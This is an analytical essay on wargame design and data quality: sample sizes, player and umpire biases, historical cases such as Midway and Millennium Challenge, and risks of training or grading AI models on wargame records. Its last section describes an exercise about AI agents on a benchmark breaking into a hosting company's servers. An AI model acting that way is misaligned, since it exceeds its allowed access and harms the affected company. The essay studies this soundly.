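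SIGNAL provides a partial test of whether expertise changes how people play. Reddie and Goldblum found only negligible differences between games with more and fewer players who had signs of expertise. In their figures, however, each additional player with a national security background raised the odds of someone using a high-yield nuclear weapon by about 40%, a statistically significant difference. Working in national security is also very different from serving in the cabinet, so the study can't show how presidents and their advisers would play.

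The objection matters more for some uses than for others. A study of ordinary players can detect a treatment's effect if the treatment affects everyone in much the same way. But an answer key meant to represent expert judgement cannot be built from ordinary players' answers, however many there are.

Easy recruitment also brings in players who ignore the goals of the game. Letchford and colleagues saw some players try to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, which the scoring made impossible, while others provoked their opponents or used nuclear weapons at random. Such players make the two groups look more alike, because the treatment doesn't affect what they do. A large game may therefore find no effect because it had too many of them.

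### What experiential games do better

Peter Perla and Ed McGrady made the best-known case for experiential games in their 2011 article *Why Wargaming Works*. They argue that players live through a story instead of reading or watching one, so a game affects them more like real experience does. *Forging Wargamers* goes further and claims that players remember their pivotal decisions for life. That is probably too strong for most games, but an officer who has lost a simulated fleet may well plan more carefully afterwards.

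Experiential games can also teach analysts about decisions. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) say a wargame's value lies in how people respond to the unexpected, and especially in the discussions in the players' rooms. All three work at the US Naval War College, where commanders play against an opposing team and experts debate the results.

Much of this value is lost when someone reuses the records as data. If a commander loses a carrier, argues with the staff for an hour and decides to withdraw, the record might contain only the order to withdraw. It would also leave out what the commander learned, which was the purpose of the game.

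The records also come from games that differ in ways nobody wrote down. A good instructor may skip a move when time is short, or add a surprise attack because the students have become complacent. These changes help the students, but two sessions with the same title may not be the same game, and an analyst who compares them may be measuring the effects of the instructor's changes.

A full transcript can still supply options for a menu, objections that an adviser should be able to answer, and examples of how officials reason. Organisers can make it more useful by asking players before and after the game what they would do in a similar crisis, then asking what changed their minds. This takes a few minutes and records some of what players learned that their moves don't show.

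### How many plays are enough

If 48 teams, the number in Lamparth and colleagues' US-China game, played a scenario and none used nuclear weapons, a true rate of use as high as 6% per team would still be just about compatible with that result. At that rate, the probability that all 48 teams would hold back is 0.94^48, or about 5%.

By the rule of three, if an event doesn't happen in *n* independent plays, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. For the 115 teams in the first scenario of the International Crisis Wargame, the limit is about 2.6%. To show that players use nuclear weapons less than 1% of the time, a designer would need about 300 plays in which no one used them. Even then, the limit would apply only to that game and to similar players.

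Comparing two treatments takes more games. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With those standards, the number of games needed for each treatment is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates under the two treatments. By the formula, telling 10% from 20% takes 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200 games per treatment. Telling 5% from 10% takes about 430. Larger differences take far fewer games, and about 30 per treatment are enough to tell 10% from 40%.

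The second scenario of the International Crisis Wargame had about 25 teams per treatment, which is enough to detect only very large differences between two treatments. The 21% and 11% rates of nuclear use represent about five and three teams, so the gap could easily be chance. The evidence that having the cyber weapon made a difference is much stronger. Only 50 of the 97 teams had it, but they included all of the roughly eight teams that used nuclear weapons. If the cyber weapon made no difference, the probability of this would be about 0.4%.

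This comparison works because the design crosses two factors, as Jensen and Valeriano's does, so every team helps to measure the effects of both the cyber weapon and the vulnerability. To tell 10% from 20% for either factor, the designers would need about 400 teams. To compare each of the four groups with every other group, they would need about 800 teams, or 4,000 players. Schneider and colleagues took two years to collect 115 teams, so at that pace 800 would take about fourteen years. This slow pace helps explain why researchers moved to online games, although SIGNAL's designers still had trouble getting three people on the website at the same time.

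### Players on the same team are not independent

Counting players instead of teams makes a sample look larger than it is. Five people who have spent an hour agreeing on a plan will probably give similar survey answers afterwards, so the fifth answer adds less information than the first.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

In this formula, *m* is the number of players in each team and *ρ* (rho) is how similar teammates' answers are. A *ρ* of 0 means that teammates agree no more than strangers do, and a *ρ* of 1 means that they always give the same answer. Dividing the number of players by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent players who would provide the same amount of information. For 580 players in teams of five, the results are:

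| Similarity within teams (*ρ*) | Design effect | Effective number of players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 580 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 414 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 264 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 193 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 116 |

An analyst can estimate *ρ* from the surveys. Teams in the same session can also resemble one another, since they share a facilitator and often a profession. If 115 teams played in sessions of about ten and *ρ* between teams were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the effective sample about 60 teams. This correction matters most for overall rates. It matters less for comparisons between treatments if every session includes every treatment, because most of what teams in a session share then cancels out.

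An analysis of SIGNAL data appears to contain this kind of mistake. Reddie and Goldblum estimated the effect of tailored weapons on nuclear use once with 425 games and once with 850 nuclear-armed players. Both estimates are 0.021, but the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, falls from 0.218 with games to 0.154 with players. A drop of this size would be expected if each game's result were counted twice, once for each nuclear-armed player, and the other published figures also fit this explanation. The player analysis looks more precise but seems to contain no new information about the treatment. This did not change the conclusion, because neither analysis found an effect, but with a borderline result, double counting could make a chance difference look like a real effect.

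### Games that are analytic in name only

Few games meet these standards. League and Dawson say that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed did not adequately measure statistical significance, account for errors and biases, or include enough control games. They attribute the small number of games to limited resources, and they admit that their own three experiments, with a few runs each, can't separate the possible explanations. They would like the field to become more scientific, with AI players helping to increase the number of games.

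Compton and colleagues think this is the wrong thing to ask of a wargame. They say wargames produce qualitative insight, and that faulting them for a lack of data is like "criticizing a historian for not using regression analysis". War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* offers a similar rule of thumb, that anyone who wants a number should use another method.

This advice suits the games that Compton and colleagues run, in which senior officers write their own orders and experts debate what happens next. It is too strict for a game like SIGNAL, which can give a good estimate of how its own players respond to a new weapon. Many games fall between the two, with a dozen teams, several treatments, and results reported as percentages. They are too small to measure differences between treatments and often too rigid to reveal much about how the players think.

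A designer who can run only twenty teams should usually give them all the same scenario, let them write their own moves, and record everything they say. Splitting them into four treatments would leave five teams in each. If one of those five used nuclear weapons, the observed rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 72%.

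## Choosing the players and allowing for their biases

More plays give a more precise estimate of what players do, but leaders in a real crisis may act differently. If every player takes the game less seriously than a leader would take a war, even a thousand plays won't remove that bias.

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) lists dozens of ways a professional game can fail to meet its objectives, many involving the players. The group, from the US Naval War College and CNA, a research centre that advises the Navy, started by recalling games that had gone wrong. They then used the parts of a game, such as its scenario and rules, to look for other possible failures. Nobody counted how often each failure happens. Rubel and Downes-Martin belonged to the group, so although their separate writings often agree with the list, they don't independently confirm it.

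### Playing for low stakes

Rubel thinks players are more willing to use force because they know that nobody will die. The effect is hard to measure, because a researcher would have to compare how similar people decide in a game and in a similar real crisis. Asking players what they would really do is a poor substitute. Downes-Martin (2009), in *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, cites research in which people could not say how they would have decided with different information. He adds that designers can't assume this problem is absent from a game about nuclear war, which no player has experienced.

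The two RAND games of the 1950s are often cited as evidence, and *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, by the political scientist John Emery, compares their results. In the mathematicians' game, the players managed nineteen countries between them on a pegboard, mostly in full view of one another. A table set the damage from a hydrogen bomb, and a first strike on an undamaged country destroyed half its capital and 30% of its population. In one round, the American and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bombs, and the third player, who ran an invented Middle Eastern power, then occupied both countries. The final round also ended in atomic war.

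In the social scientists' game, regional specialists and diplomats played governments and wrote their own moves. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of important people. RAND ran this game four times in 1955 and 1956, and no player used nuclear weapons. W. P. Davison, who later directed a similar game at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote that people who had called for bold policies became cautious once they felt "a sense of crushing responsibility".

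Emery concludes that realism engaged the players' emotions and made them hold back. That may be right, but the games also had different players, roles and rules, and any of these differences could explain the results. The social scientists' referees could reject unrealistic moves, and every team except the American one had to do what it thought its government would do. Emery admits that nobody is certain why the mathematicians' players used nuclear weapons so readily.

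People played both of the RAND games that Emery compared, so the comparison can't show what happens when computers replace people. AI researchers have described his work differently. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, write that he found computer models escalating more than people did. Lamparth and colleagues and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) also present his work as being about computer-assisted games. RAND automated players later. Levin and Builder (1982), in *New Methods for Strategic Analysis*, describe machine players built so that analysts could reproduce and debate the reasons for each action, and Bennett and Davis (1984), in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, describe a system in which software could play any or all sides.

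*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) provides better evidence on real officials. It examines the records of 26 American political-military games played between 1958 and 1972, many of which included senior officials. Players used nuclear weapons in only two of the 26. *Article Review 120* (Ludvik, 2019) lists Pauly's counts of the reasons players gave for restraint. Fear of retaliation came up in twelve games, the view that nuclear weapons had no military use in the situation in nine, and worry about reputation in eight. Ethics came up in three and the danger of setting a precedent in one. The designers of one game, DETEX, tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive as possible, but the players still saw no good use for them.

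Low stakes don't make all officials reckless. Of 77 people who reported on their involvement in the MIT games, 50 called it "extreme" or "intense". During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Pentagon official who had recently played games designed by the economist Thomas Schelling said the crisis showed how realistic the games were.

But Pauly's figure of two games in 26 is hard to interpret. Ludvik finds about a quarter of the classifications of players' reasons debatable and points out that the published material has few details about most of the scenarios. One is described only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stood by, nobody would have expected nuclear use. Absorbing games don't always produce restraint either. The European Leadership Network describes the 1983 game Proud Prophet, which ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and shocked its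 players.

So the direction of this bias is uncertain and may differ between games. A designer can at least test whether raising the stakes a little changes decisions, for instance by telling a random half of the teams that they will have to defend their choices to a panel of former ministers. This would measure the effect of accountability, though facing a panel is a much weaker pressure than the prospect of killing millions of people.

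### Pressure to make something happen

People who spend a day on a nuclear crisis game expect a nuclear crisis. Weuve and colleagues warn that bored players like to "stir things up", and that players who feel they have no control behave similarly. The victory conditions can add to the pressure to escalate, as in Downes-Martin's example of a game meant to explore de-escalation in which players have to escalate the fighting to win.

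Designers may also have made the most important decision before anyone plays. Michaels (2024) argues in *Politically unthinkable?* that designers of nuclear scenarios normally assume the weapons will be used and examine what happens next. He thinks this explains why nuclear use is common in scenarios even though no leader has ordered it since 1945, despite dozens of wars and crises involving nuclear states. In a Center for Strategic and International Studies game described by The Republic of Agora (2024), experts played fifteen versions of a war between the United States and China set in 2028. They acted as operational commanders who could recommend nuclear strikes or a negotiated settlement, and the designers kept political factors to a minimum. The study states that it did not address how likely nuclear use was. Someone who later pooled the fifteen plays with other crisis games could easily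 lose that caveat.

The pressure to act probably makes players use force more often, and a designer can estimate how much more. The designer could randomly assign some teams a scenario in which little happens, such as a routine patrol and a radar contact that turns out to be a fishing boat, and give them the same menu of actions as the other teams. If 5% of those teams still attack, some of the attacks in the main scenario probably have little to do with the crisis either.

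A known ending can have a similar effect by making the last round a safe time to attack, although Reddie and Goldblum's evidence for this from SIGNAL was inconclusive. It could also make slow measures such as sanctions look useless. In an essay printed with *Wargame Pathologies*, Rubel writes that when a military game on a fixed schedule runs short of time, the director often jumps ahead and assumes decisions that the players never made. A dataset should mark these decisions as the director's or leave them out.

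Ending the game at random keeps players from knowing which round is last, so they always have to consider a possible reply. If the game has a one in five chance of stopping after each round, it lasts five rounds on average. Scheduling is difficult, though, because about 11% of games would go beyond ten rounds (0.8^10).

### Playing unfamiliar countries and jobs

Wargamers usually call their own side Blue and the opponent Red. Weuve and colleagues describe two opposite mistakes in playing Red. Some players decide as their own government would (mirror-imaging), and others follow the opponent's published doctrine rigidly, which makes Red too predictable. Either mistake could make the opponent look more or less aggressive than it is.

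Finding better Red players is hard. Downes-Martin notes that expatriates may have political agendas or know little about how their former government decides. Citizens who know the other country well and can get a security clearance are rare. He suggests recording what Red intended by each move and what Blue thought it meant. Blue's interpretation is useful data even if it is wrong, because Blue's players come from the culture they represent. Red's interpretation of Blue is suspect unless Red's players also come from the culture they represent. A dataset should therefore record which side made each decision and where the players came from.

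Players can also be unfamiliar with the role they are given. Weuve and colleagues would accept a former ambassador as president in a game about reorganising NATO, but not a junior naval officer. Players whose roles are too far above their experience tend to concentrate on the tactical details they know. They may win the battle but start a global war, because nobody told them that avoiding one was part of the job. Designers can supply some of the missing experience through the briefing and the options they give players.

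Players' own ratings of their expertise aren't a reliable way to select them. Downes-Martin cites psychology experiments by Justin Kruger and David Dunning in which the least competent quarter of participants rated themselves above average. In Unified Course 04, a wargame at the Naval War College, several players claimed world-class expertise in twenty or more new concepts. Downes-Martin suggests giving players a short test at registration. The scores would also let an analyst check whether players who understood the subject made different choices.

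### Rank, groupthink and sponsors

A team may agree because of groupthink, the tendency of a group to settle on a view without properly testing it. For example, its members may simply follow an admiral who spoke first. According to Weuve and colleagues, players also change their behaviour when officials from their own service are watching, or when they know who will read the report. Downes-Martin thinks that many players are really trying to please their boss or their branch of the military, so a naval officer may try to keep the carriers from being sunk.

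All this comes from practitioners' experience, and it doesn't point to a general direction of bias, because deference pushes decisions towards whatever the senior person prefers, which could be restraint or attack. Deference also makes teams look more certain than their members are. It is fairly easy to measure. Each player writes down a choice in private before and after the discussion, and the analyst counts how often people moved towards the most senior player's choice. A designer could also have the senior player speak last in a random half of the teams.

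Senior people can change the game itself as well as the moves made in it. *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) describes three groups who do this: the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor. Downes-Martin watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game while it was being played, which seriously damaged the results for the four-star officer who had sponsored it. In another large game, senior officers insisted on changes partway through, so analysts could no longer connect events before the changes with those after.

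He advises the director to interview the sponsor in person and ask what they want from the game, why they want it, why they don't already have it and when they are leaving their post. The last question matters because officers change jobs often, and a report that arrives after the sponsor has left may have no effect. He also recommends that senior players agree to the design beforehand, that the sponsor not control the game's funding, and that the report record any change made under pressure. Someone building a dataset should treat the plays before and after such a change as two different games.

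Sponsors usually push results towards a plan or weapon they already favour. Rubel's essay describes an extreme case, in which a sponsor does the planning and assessment in private and then invites hand-picked guests to discuss the results. Wargamers call this a BOGSAT, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table". A BOGSAT report contains opinions but no decisions made in play, so it adds nothing to a dataset of crisis decisions, even if it is titled a "wargame".

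### Players who learn the game

Downes-Martin recommends running repeated games with the same players, since there may be no other way to become an expert in something that has never happened. But people who play repeatedly also learn the rules and may exploit them. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played NAVTAG, a computer game formerly used for training. He kept his radars off until the computer switched from two-minute turns to thirty-second turns. He knew the switch meant that missiles were on their way, so he turned on his radars and shot at them.

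That officer became better at NAVTAG without becoming better at naval warfare. This kind of learning skews the data towards whatever the rules reward, while learning about the crisis may make the data more realistic. To tell the two apart, an analyst needs to know how many times each player has played. If experienced players lose their advantage when the designer changes a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the length of a turn, they had probably learned the software. If the dataset has no player identifiers, the simplest precaution is to use only sessions where nobody had played before.

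### Who can stand in for a cabinet

Cabinet members rarely have time for research games, so most players are substitutes. In *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World...* (2006), Alex Mintz, Steven Redd and Arnold Vedlitz gave students and military officers the same decision problem about terrorism and found significant differences between the two groups. They concluded that students are often a poor substitute for people who make national security decisions.

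Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) is more encouraging. Kertzer combined 48 pairs of experiments that tested the same treatments on political elites and on ordinary people, giving 162 comparisons. He found that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. He also analysed 43 years of American opinion surveys and found that many differences in attitudes came from the make-up of the groups rather than the elites' expertise.

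Pauly found that strategic elites in wargames were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. Ludvik considers this one of the study's most solid findings and takes it as a warning against using public surveys to explain what leaders do. The games were not identical, so some of the difference may come from the scenarios.

These findings can be reconciled because they measure different things. Kertzer's review is mostly evidence about how people respond to a change, while Pauly's comparison is about how often players cross the nuclear threshold. Students could use nuclear weapons twice as often as officials and still respond in the same direction when a designer adds a new weapon to the scenario. Students are therefore safer to use in experiments than in answer keys for AI. Similar responses to a treatment also don't show that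 experts and novices are equally good at forecasting.

### What reweighting can correct

Suppose a dataset contains 500 plays of one scenario, 400 by students and 100 by officials. Students choose force in 30% of their plays and officials in 18%. The overall rate is 27.6%, but it is close to the students' rate mainly because students were easier to recruit.

The analyst wants to know what a real advisory group would do. Say that three-quarters of its members would be experienced officials and a quarter would be newcomers to government, and that students are a fair substitute for newcomers. Reweighting gives each background its share of the real group:

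0.75 × 18% + 0.25 × 30% = 21%

This counts each official's play 3.75 times (75% of the real group divided by 20% of the data) and each student's play about 0.31 times. The estimate depends heavily on only 100 plays, and the effective sample falls from 500 to about 173. The weighting also assumes that the officials who played resemble the ones who would decide. If most of them were retired colonels, the weights would give retired colonels more influence, which may not improve the estimate.

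Now suppose the game's low stakes raise every player's use of force by ten percentage points. The last column shows what the same kinds of people would do in a real crisis, which no analyst could see.

| Background | Share of plays | Share of real group | Force in the game | Force in a real crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students or newcomers | 80% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Officials | 20% | 75% | 18% | 8% |
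| Whole group, reweighted | | | 21% | 11% |

Reweighting removed the error from having too many students but not the ten-point error. No other choice of weights would remove it, because a weighted average of 18% and 30% lies between them, and the right answer is 11%. Recruiting another thousand officials wouldn't help either, since they would also be playing a game. The analyst could subtract the bias if its size were known, but finding that out takes evidence from outside the game.

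A shared bias does less harm to a comparison between two treatments than to an estimate of either rate, as long as it adds the same amount to both. If the true rates of choosing force are 8% and 13%, a bias that adds ten points to each would produce rates of 18% and 23%, and the gap would still be five points. But a bias that doubled each rate would produce 16% and 26%, and the gap would grow to ten points.

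### What a model inherits from its players

A model trained to copy all 500 plays would learn to choose force about 27.6% of the time in this scenario. Training on the reweighted plays would lower that to about 21%, still above the 11% rate. Either model would copy the choices of bored or deferential players, even though a model can't itself be bored or afraid of an admiral.

The same bias distorts grading. If a tester uses the reweighted choices as an answer key, a model that always recommends what the real group would do will lose marks. The model recommends force in 11% of plays, but force is the correct answer in the key for 21%, so the two must disagree in at least 10% of plays. A model that perfectly copied the players' habits would get full marks.

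Developers can use good records to reduce biases that vary from one play to the next. If the data show the round number, the player's background and whether an observer was present, a developer can drop the last rounds or train the model to answer as an official would. Without the round number, a model might learn that sudden attacks are normal without learning that players made them because the game was about to end. Neither records nor weights can reduce a bias that affects every play equally, because no play is free of it.

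Players' biases about other countries need separate treatment. A model trained on games in which American officers played China would learn how those officers expect China to act. It might predict Chinese leaders' decisions badly even if it predicted American players' decisions well, and testing it on similar games wouldn't reveal the problem. It is safer to use Red teams' decisions as examples of an opponent's possible actions than as evidence of how a real opponent would act.

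Some of the pressure to act may come from a model's original training text, before any wargame data is used. That text probably includes many of the nuclear scenarios that Michaels criticises for skipping the decision. Panda and Reddie suggest in War on the Rocks that nuclear strategists may now have a responsibility to consider how their writing shapes what AI systems learn about nuclear war.

Removing every human weakness from the data would also be a mistake. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that players' grudges, preferences and forgetfulness help games resemble real conflicts, and that language models lack them. A grudge against the game's facilitator is noise, but distrust between two officials who have worked together for years might well affect a real crisis. A developer who wants to predict what a cabinet will do should keep behaviour like this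 distrust in the data, but one who wants to give the cabinet better advice may not want the model to copy it.

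## Deciding the outcome of each move

Players choose the moves in a wargame, but an umpire usually decides what those moves achieve. In a crisis without precedent, the umpire has no similar case to consult. If the umpire believes that blockades usually bring the other side to the negotiating table, teams that order a blockade will usually get talks, and a model rewarded for good outcomes will learn to recommend blockades. A tester who grades models on the same outcomes will measure how well they agree with the umpire. Running more games with this umpire would measure the umpire's opinion more precisely, but it would add no evidence about whether blockades lead to talks.

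Rulings also shape every move that follows. Rubel calls defects that corrupt a simulation's causes and effects "game artifacts". If an umpire reads a battle result from the wrong table, the error taints all later decisions that depend on it. Rubel adds that directors shouldn't excuse such errors as the "fog of war", because nobody designed them into the game.

An umpire's mistake makes the data unreliable for some uses but not others. If the umpire wrongly rules that a carrier has sunk, the commander still makes a real decision about what to do next. A record that includes what the umpire told the commander is therefore good evidence of how officers respond to such news, though poor evidence of how easily carriers sink.

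### Rules, judgement and panels

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) takes the standard names for adjudication methods from a US Naval War College handbook. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine the result. The Prussian games of the 1820s used dice and tables to decide outcomes such as the effect of a cannon firing at a line of infantry, and SIGNAL's software does much the same. This method treats every team equally and gives the umpire's preferences little influence. But the rules cover only the moves the designer foresaw, and a mistaken rule produces the same mistake every time.

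In free adjudication, umpires decide outcomes from professional judgement and experience. By the 1870s many umpires had turned to judgement because the rules were too slow. Hanley (2017) writes in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* that looser methods became more popular as wargaming spread after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870. A free umpire can handle a move that nobody expected, such as an offer of secret talks through a third country. The drawback is that the umpire's theories about what would happen are not written down. The project page *wargaming research* calls it a strong assumption that these unwritten theories will keep a game realistic, and raises the question of how to ensure that experts apply them consistently.

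Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets the lead adjudicator change the result. To prepare for this, the Naval War College brings military and scientific experts together to agree on the probabilities of common engagements, such as a ballistic missile attack on a ship. Umpires then consult tables of these probabilities during play. The tables suit questions that depend mostly on physics, but it is much harder to write one for whether a government will believe a nuclear threat.

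A panel can replace the single umpire under any of these methods. In the version that the wargame designer Tom Mouat recommends for policy games, all participants estimate a move's chance of success independently and reveal their estimates together. Groups of fewer than about twenty use the median, so one extreme estimate has little effect. In matrix games, which Chris Engle invented, players argue instead of estimating. According to *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, they argue for their own actions and against their opponents', then the referee sets a probability and rolls dice. Involving everyone takes time, and a panel can't correct a mistake that most of its members share.

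Compton and colleagues prefer human umpires partly because people can question an umpire's reasoning but often accept a computer's ruling without question, a tendency known as automation bias. This is a fair point during a game, but anyone who opens the dataset years later can examine the umpire's reasoning only if someone wrote it down.

### Adjudicators as players

Stephen Downes-Martin thinks the usual methods fail in exactly the cases that interest people who want crisis data. *Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2013) gives two causes: designers wrongly assume that adjudicators are impartial controllers when they are really the dominant players, and designers make the players' decisions the game's main output.

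Downes-Martin set out the argument in a 2011 talk, also titled *Adjudication*. In a fight between small units, physics and long experience limit what can happen, so the adjudicator only has to choose among known possibilities. Nobody has fought an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, so there are no statistics for one. The adjudicators have to decide what could happen, then what did happen, and then what each team learns about it. They know as little about such a war as the players do, so they make up the rules "from a position of ignorance". They may have better expert advisers than the players, but Downes-Martin points out that it would then be odd for those experts not to be players themselves.

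His first remedy is to treat the adjudicators as players and analyse their decisions too. The second is to record why people made or rejected each decision, because he considers the reasoning more useful than the choice. People tend to keep their beliefs even when evidence contradicts them, so he expects the beliefs players show in a game to indicate how they would interpret events in a real crisis.

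A nuclear game at the Naval War College in 2009 put part of this into practice. For each move, analysts compared the message a team meant to send with the message its adversary received, and the response it wanted with the response it got. These records could show that one side dispersed its bombers to protect them, and that the other raised its alert level because it thought an attack was coming. A list of moves might show only the dispersal and the alert. The analysts didn't collect the same information from the adjudicators, although Downes-Martin says the design would easily allow it.

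Downes-Martin acknowledges that the link between beliefs in a game and beliefs in a crisis is a hypothesis. He also warns that people's statements about their own beliefs are unreliable, so analysts can't take written reasons at face value.

### The Japanese carriers at Midway

The best-known story of a reversed ruling comes from the Japanese navy's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), by the curator Rob Doane, recounts the usual version. Senior commanders played the game aboard the battleship Yamato from 1 to 4 May 1942, with Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome in charge. The American player sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and got nine hits, enough to sink the carriers Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki cut the hits to three, so only Kaga sank, and it reappeared in a later game about New Caledonia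 and Fiji. In the real battle a month later, American aircraft destroyed both ships and two other carriers.

Doane gives two reasons for caution about this story, which wargamers often tell as an example of arrogance. First, it rests on one witness, Fuchida Mitsuo, who wrote about the game years later and whose account of the battle contains known errors. No records of the game survive. Second, Ugaki's ruling may have been sound. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs at the carriers from high altitude and hit nothing, while dive bombers did the damage.

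The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* contains a different version. In it, the officer playing the Americans did what the American commander, Admiral Nimitz, later did in the battle, and the umpire ruled those actions "impossible". This is hard to reconcile with the version in which land-based bombers attacked and Ugaki changed only the number of hits.

Even if Fuchida remembered correctly, neither ruling would be a good label for training a model. From nine hits, the model would learn that high-altitude bombers could easily sink carriers, while from three it might learn that the carriers were fairly safe from American aircraft. The game's result resembled the real one, but for the wrong reason, so a dataset that recorded only the sunken ships would make the original ruling look much better than it was.

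### Refloating the fleet in Millennium Challenge

Better records survive from Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million exercise in which the US military combined live forces with computer simulation. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* reports more than 13,500 participants. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, a Gulf power that most participants took to be Iraq or Iran. He expected an American attack, so he struck first with missiles and speedboats loaded with explosives. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) reports that Red sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, within about ten minutes. The control team then refloated the ships.

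Van Riper described the rulings in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a secret report that the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. A retired naval officer with thirty years' experience judged which ships the attack would have destroyed. The control team counted only four, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper called the team's figure "re-engineered" from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [the American force] to continue the exercise". He wrote that similar gaps between the simulation and the rulings continued throughout the exercise, including for air and land forces.

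The simulation had its own faults. Van Riper acknowledges in his report that a software limitation had stopped American missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When the naval expert removed all hits by these air-launched missiles, the fleet's losses fell by one ship, a cruiser. Other errors favoured the Americans, who fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than they would have had, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. The blog Naval Gazing (2018) also argues that the software moved the American ships unrealistically close to shore to match the live exercise, but admits that the official report doesn't attribute the losses to this.

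Accounts differ on why the control team overruled the attack. The Spokesman-Review reports, citing Van Riper, that an adjudicator decided it "wouldn't have happened" in a real war. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, told Zenko that he had little choice, because real troops were waiting to practise a landing and had only 36 hours to do it. An adjudicator's judgement about war might belong in a dataset, but Kernan's reason concerns only the schedule. Kernan's deputy denied that anyone had "cooked" the books. The command later conceded in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that limits on Red had left "the end state" scripted. Zenko also cautions that most retellings give only Van Riper's side.

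Refloating the ships was reasonable because it let thousands of people continue training, but recording the refloated fleet as the result of the attack would be a mistake. A usable record would keep the simulation's losses, the expert's corrected list and the control team's ruling in separate fields, and mark the refloating as a reset. It would also need to show who gave Red's orders. According to Van Riper, the exercise director began directing Red's forces on 29 July, so many of Red's later decisions came from the people running the exercise.

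### How much AI rulings change on a second run

Neither case shows how often an adjudicator would rule differently if given the same moves again. The share of rulings that change is the noise floor. Epstein, founder of the wargaming consultancy Long Game Project, measured it for AI adjudicators using nine games from one of his company's exercises. The exercise concerns an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven roles, including the lab, the investigators and a regulator, act over six turns. The players followed a script, which gave 42 actions per game and 378 in all.

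For each action, the player states a chance of success and lists arguments for and against. The adjudicator sets a target number and a bonus, and the action succeeds if a 20-sided die plus the bonus reaches the target. Epstein kept every die roll fixed and compared four methods:

- Under the rigid method, the target is (100 − the stated percentage) / 5 + 1. The bonus is the number of arguments for minus the number against, capped at three either way, plus any adjustment for the player's resources.
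- Under the semi-rigid method, an AI judge starts from these numbers and may adjust them within limits, giving its reasons.
- Under the free method, an AI judge sets both numbers itself and treats the player's stated chance as just another claim.
- On the panel, four models from different developers each make a free ruling, and the median of their implied chances decides.

In Epstein's example, a player claims a 60% chance of success and rolls a 10. The rigid formula gives a target of 40 / 5 + 1 = 9. A bonus of 2 raises the roll to 12, so the action succeeds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, sets a target of 12 with no bonus, so the same roll fails.

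The rigid ruling gave this action a 70% chance, since any roll of 7 or higher would succeed. Gemini gave it 45%. The two rulings lead to different outcomes only on rolls of 7 to 11, a quarter of the possible rolls. If the die had shown 15, both would have recorded a success and the results would not have shown the disagreement. Datasets should therefore include the chance that the adjudicator assigned as well as whether the action succeeded.

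Epstein ran two judges again on the same actions and rolls. The table shows the share of outcomes that changed:

| AI judge | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 6.1% | 13.5% |

A judge that starts from a rule should vary less than one that doesn't, but the difference is large. The judges did not become stable just by copying the formula. Under the semi-rigid method, Opus kept the formula's target on only 16% of actions, compared with 93% for Gemini, yet Opus varied less.

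The noise floor matters most when comparing two judges. Replacing Opus with Gemini under the free method changed 17.5% of outcomes, but two judges with no real difference between them would still disagree on about 14.7%, because each varies from run to run. That leaves about 3 percentage points that the change of model could explain, and the semi-rigid method gives a similar figure. Nine games are too few to confirm a difference that small.

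Small error rates add up over a game. If each of 42 rulings had an independent 3% chance of changing, about 28% of repeated games would match the original on every outcome. With a 14% chance, only about 0.2% would. In a live game, players would also react to the first changed result, so the repeated game would diverge further from the original. Epstein's fixed script prevents such reactions, so his figures describe single rulings and don't show how far a whole game would change.

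### When the totals hide the changes

The panel changed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the rigid formula had produced. The number of successes rose by only 8, from 271 to 279, because the panel turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The overall success rate therefore stayed almost the same, even though a model trained on individual moves would be given a different label for about one move in nine.

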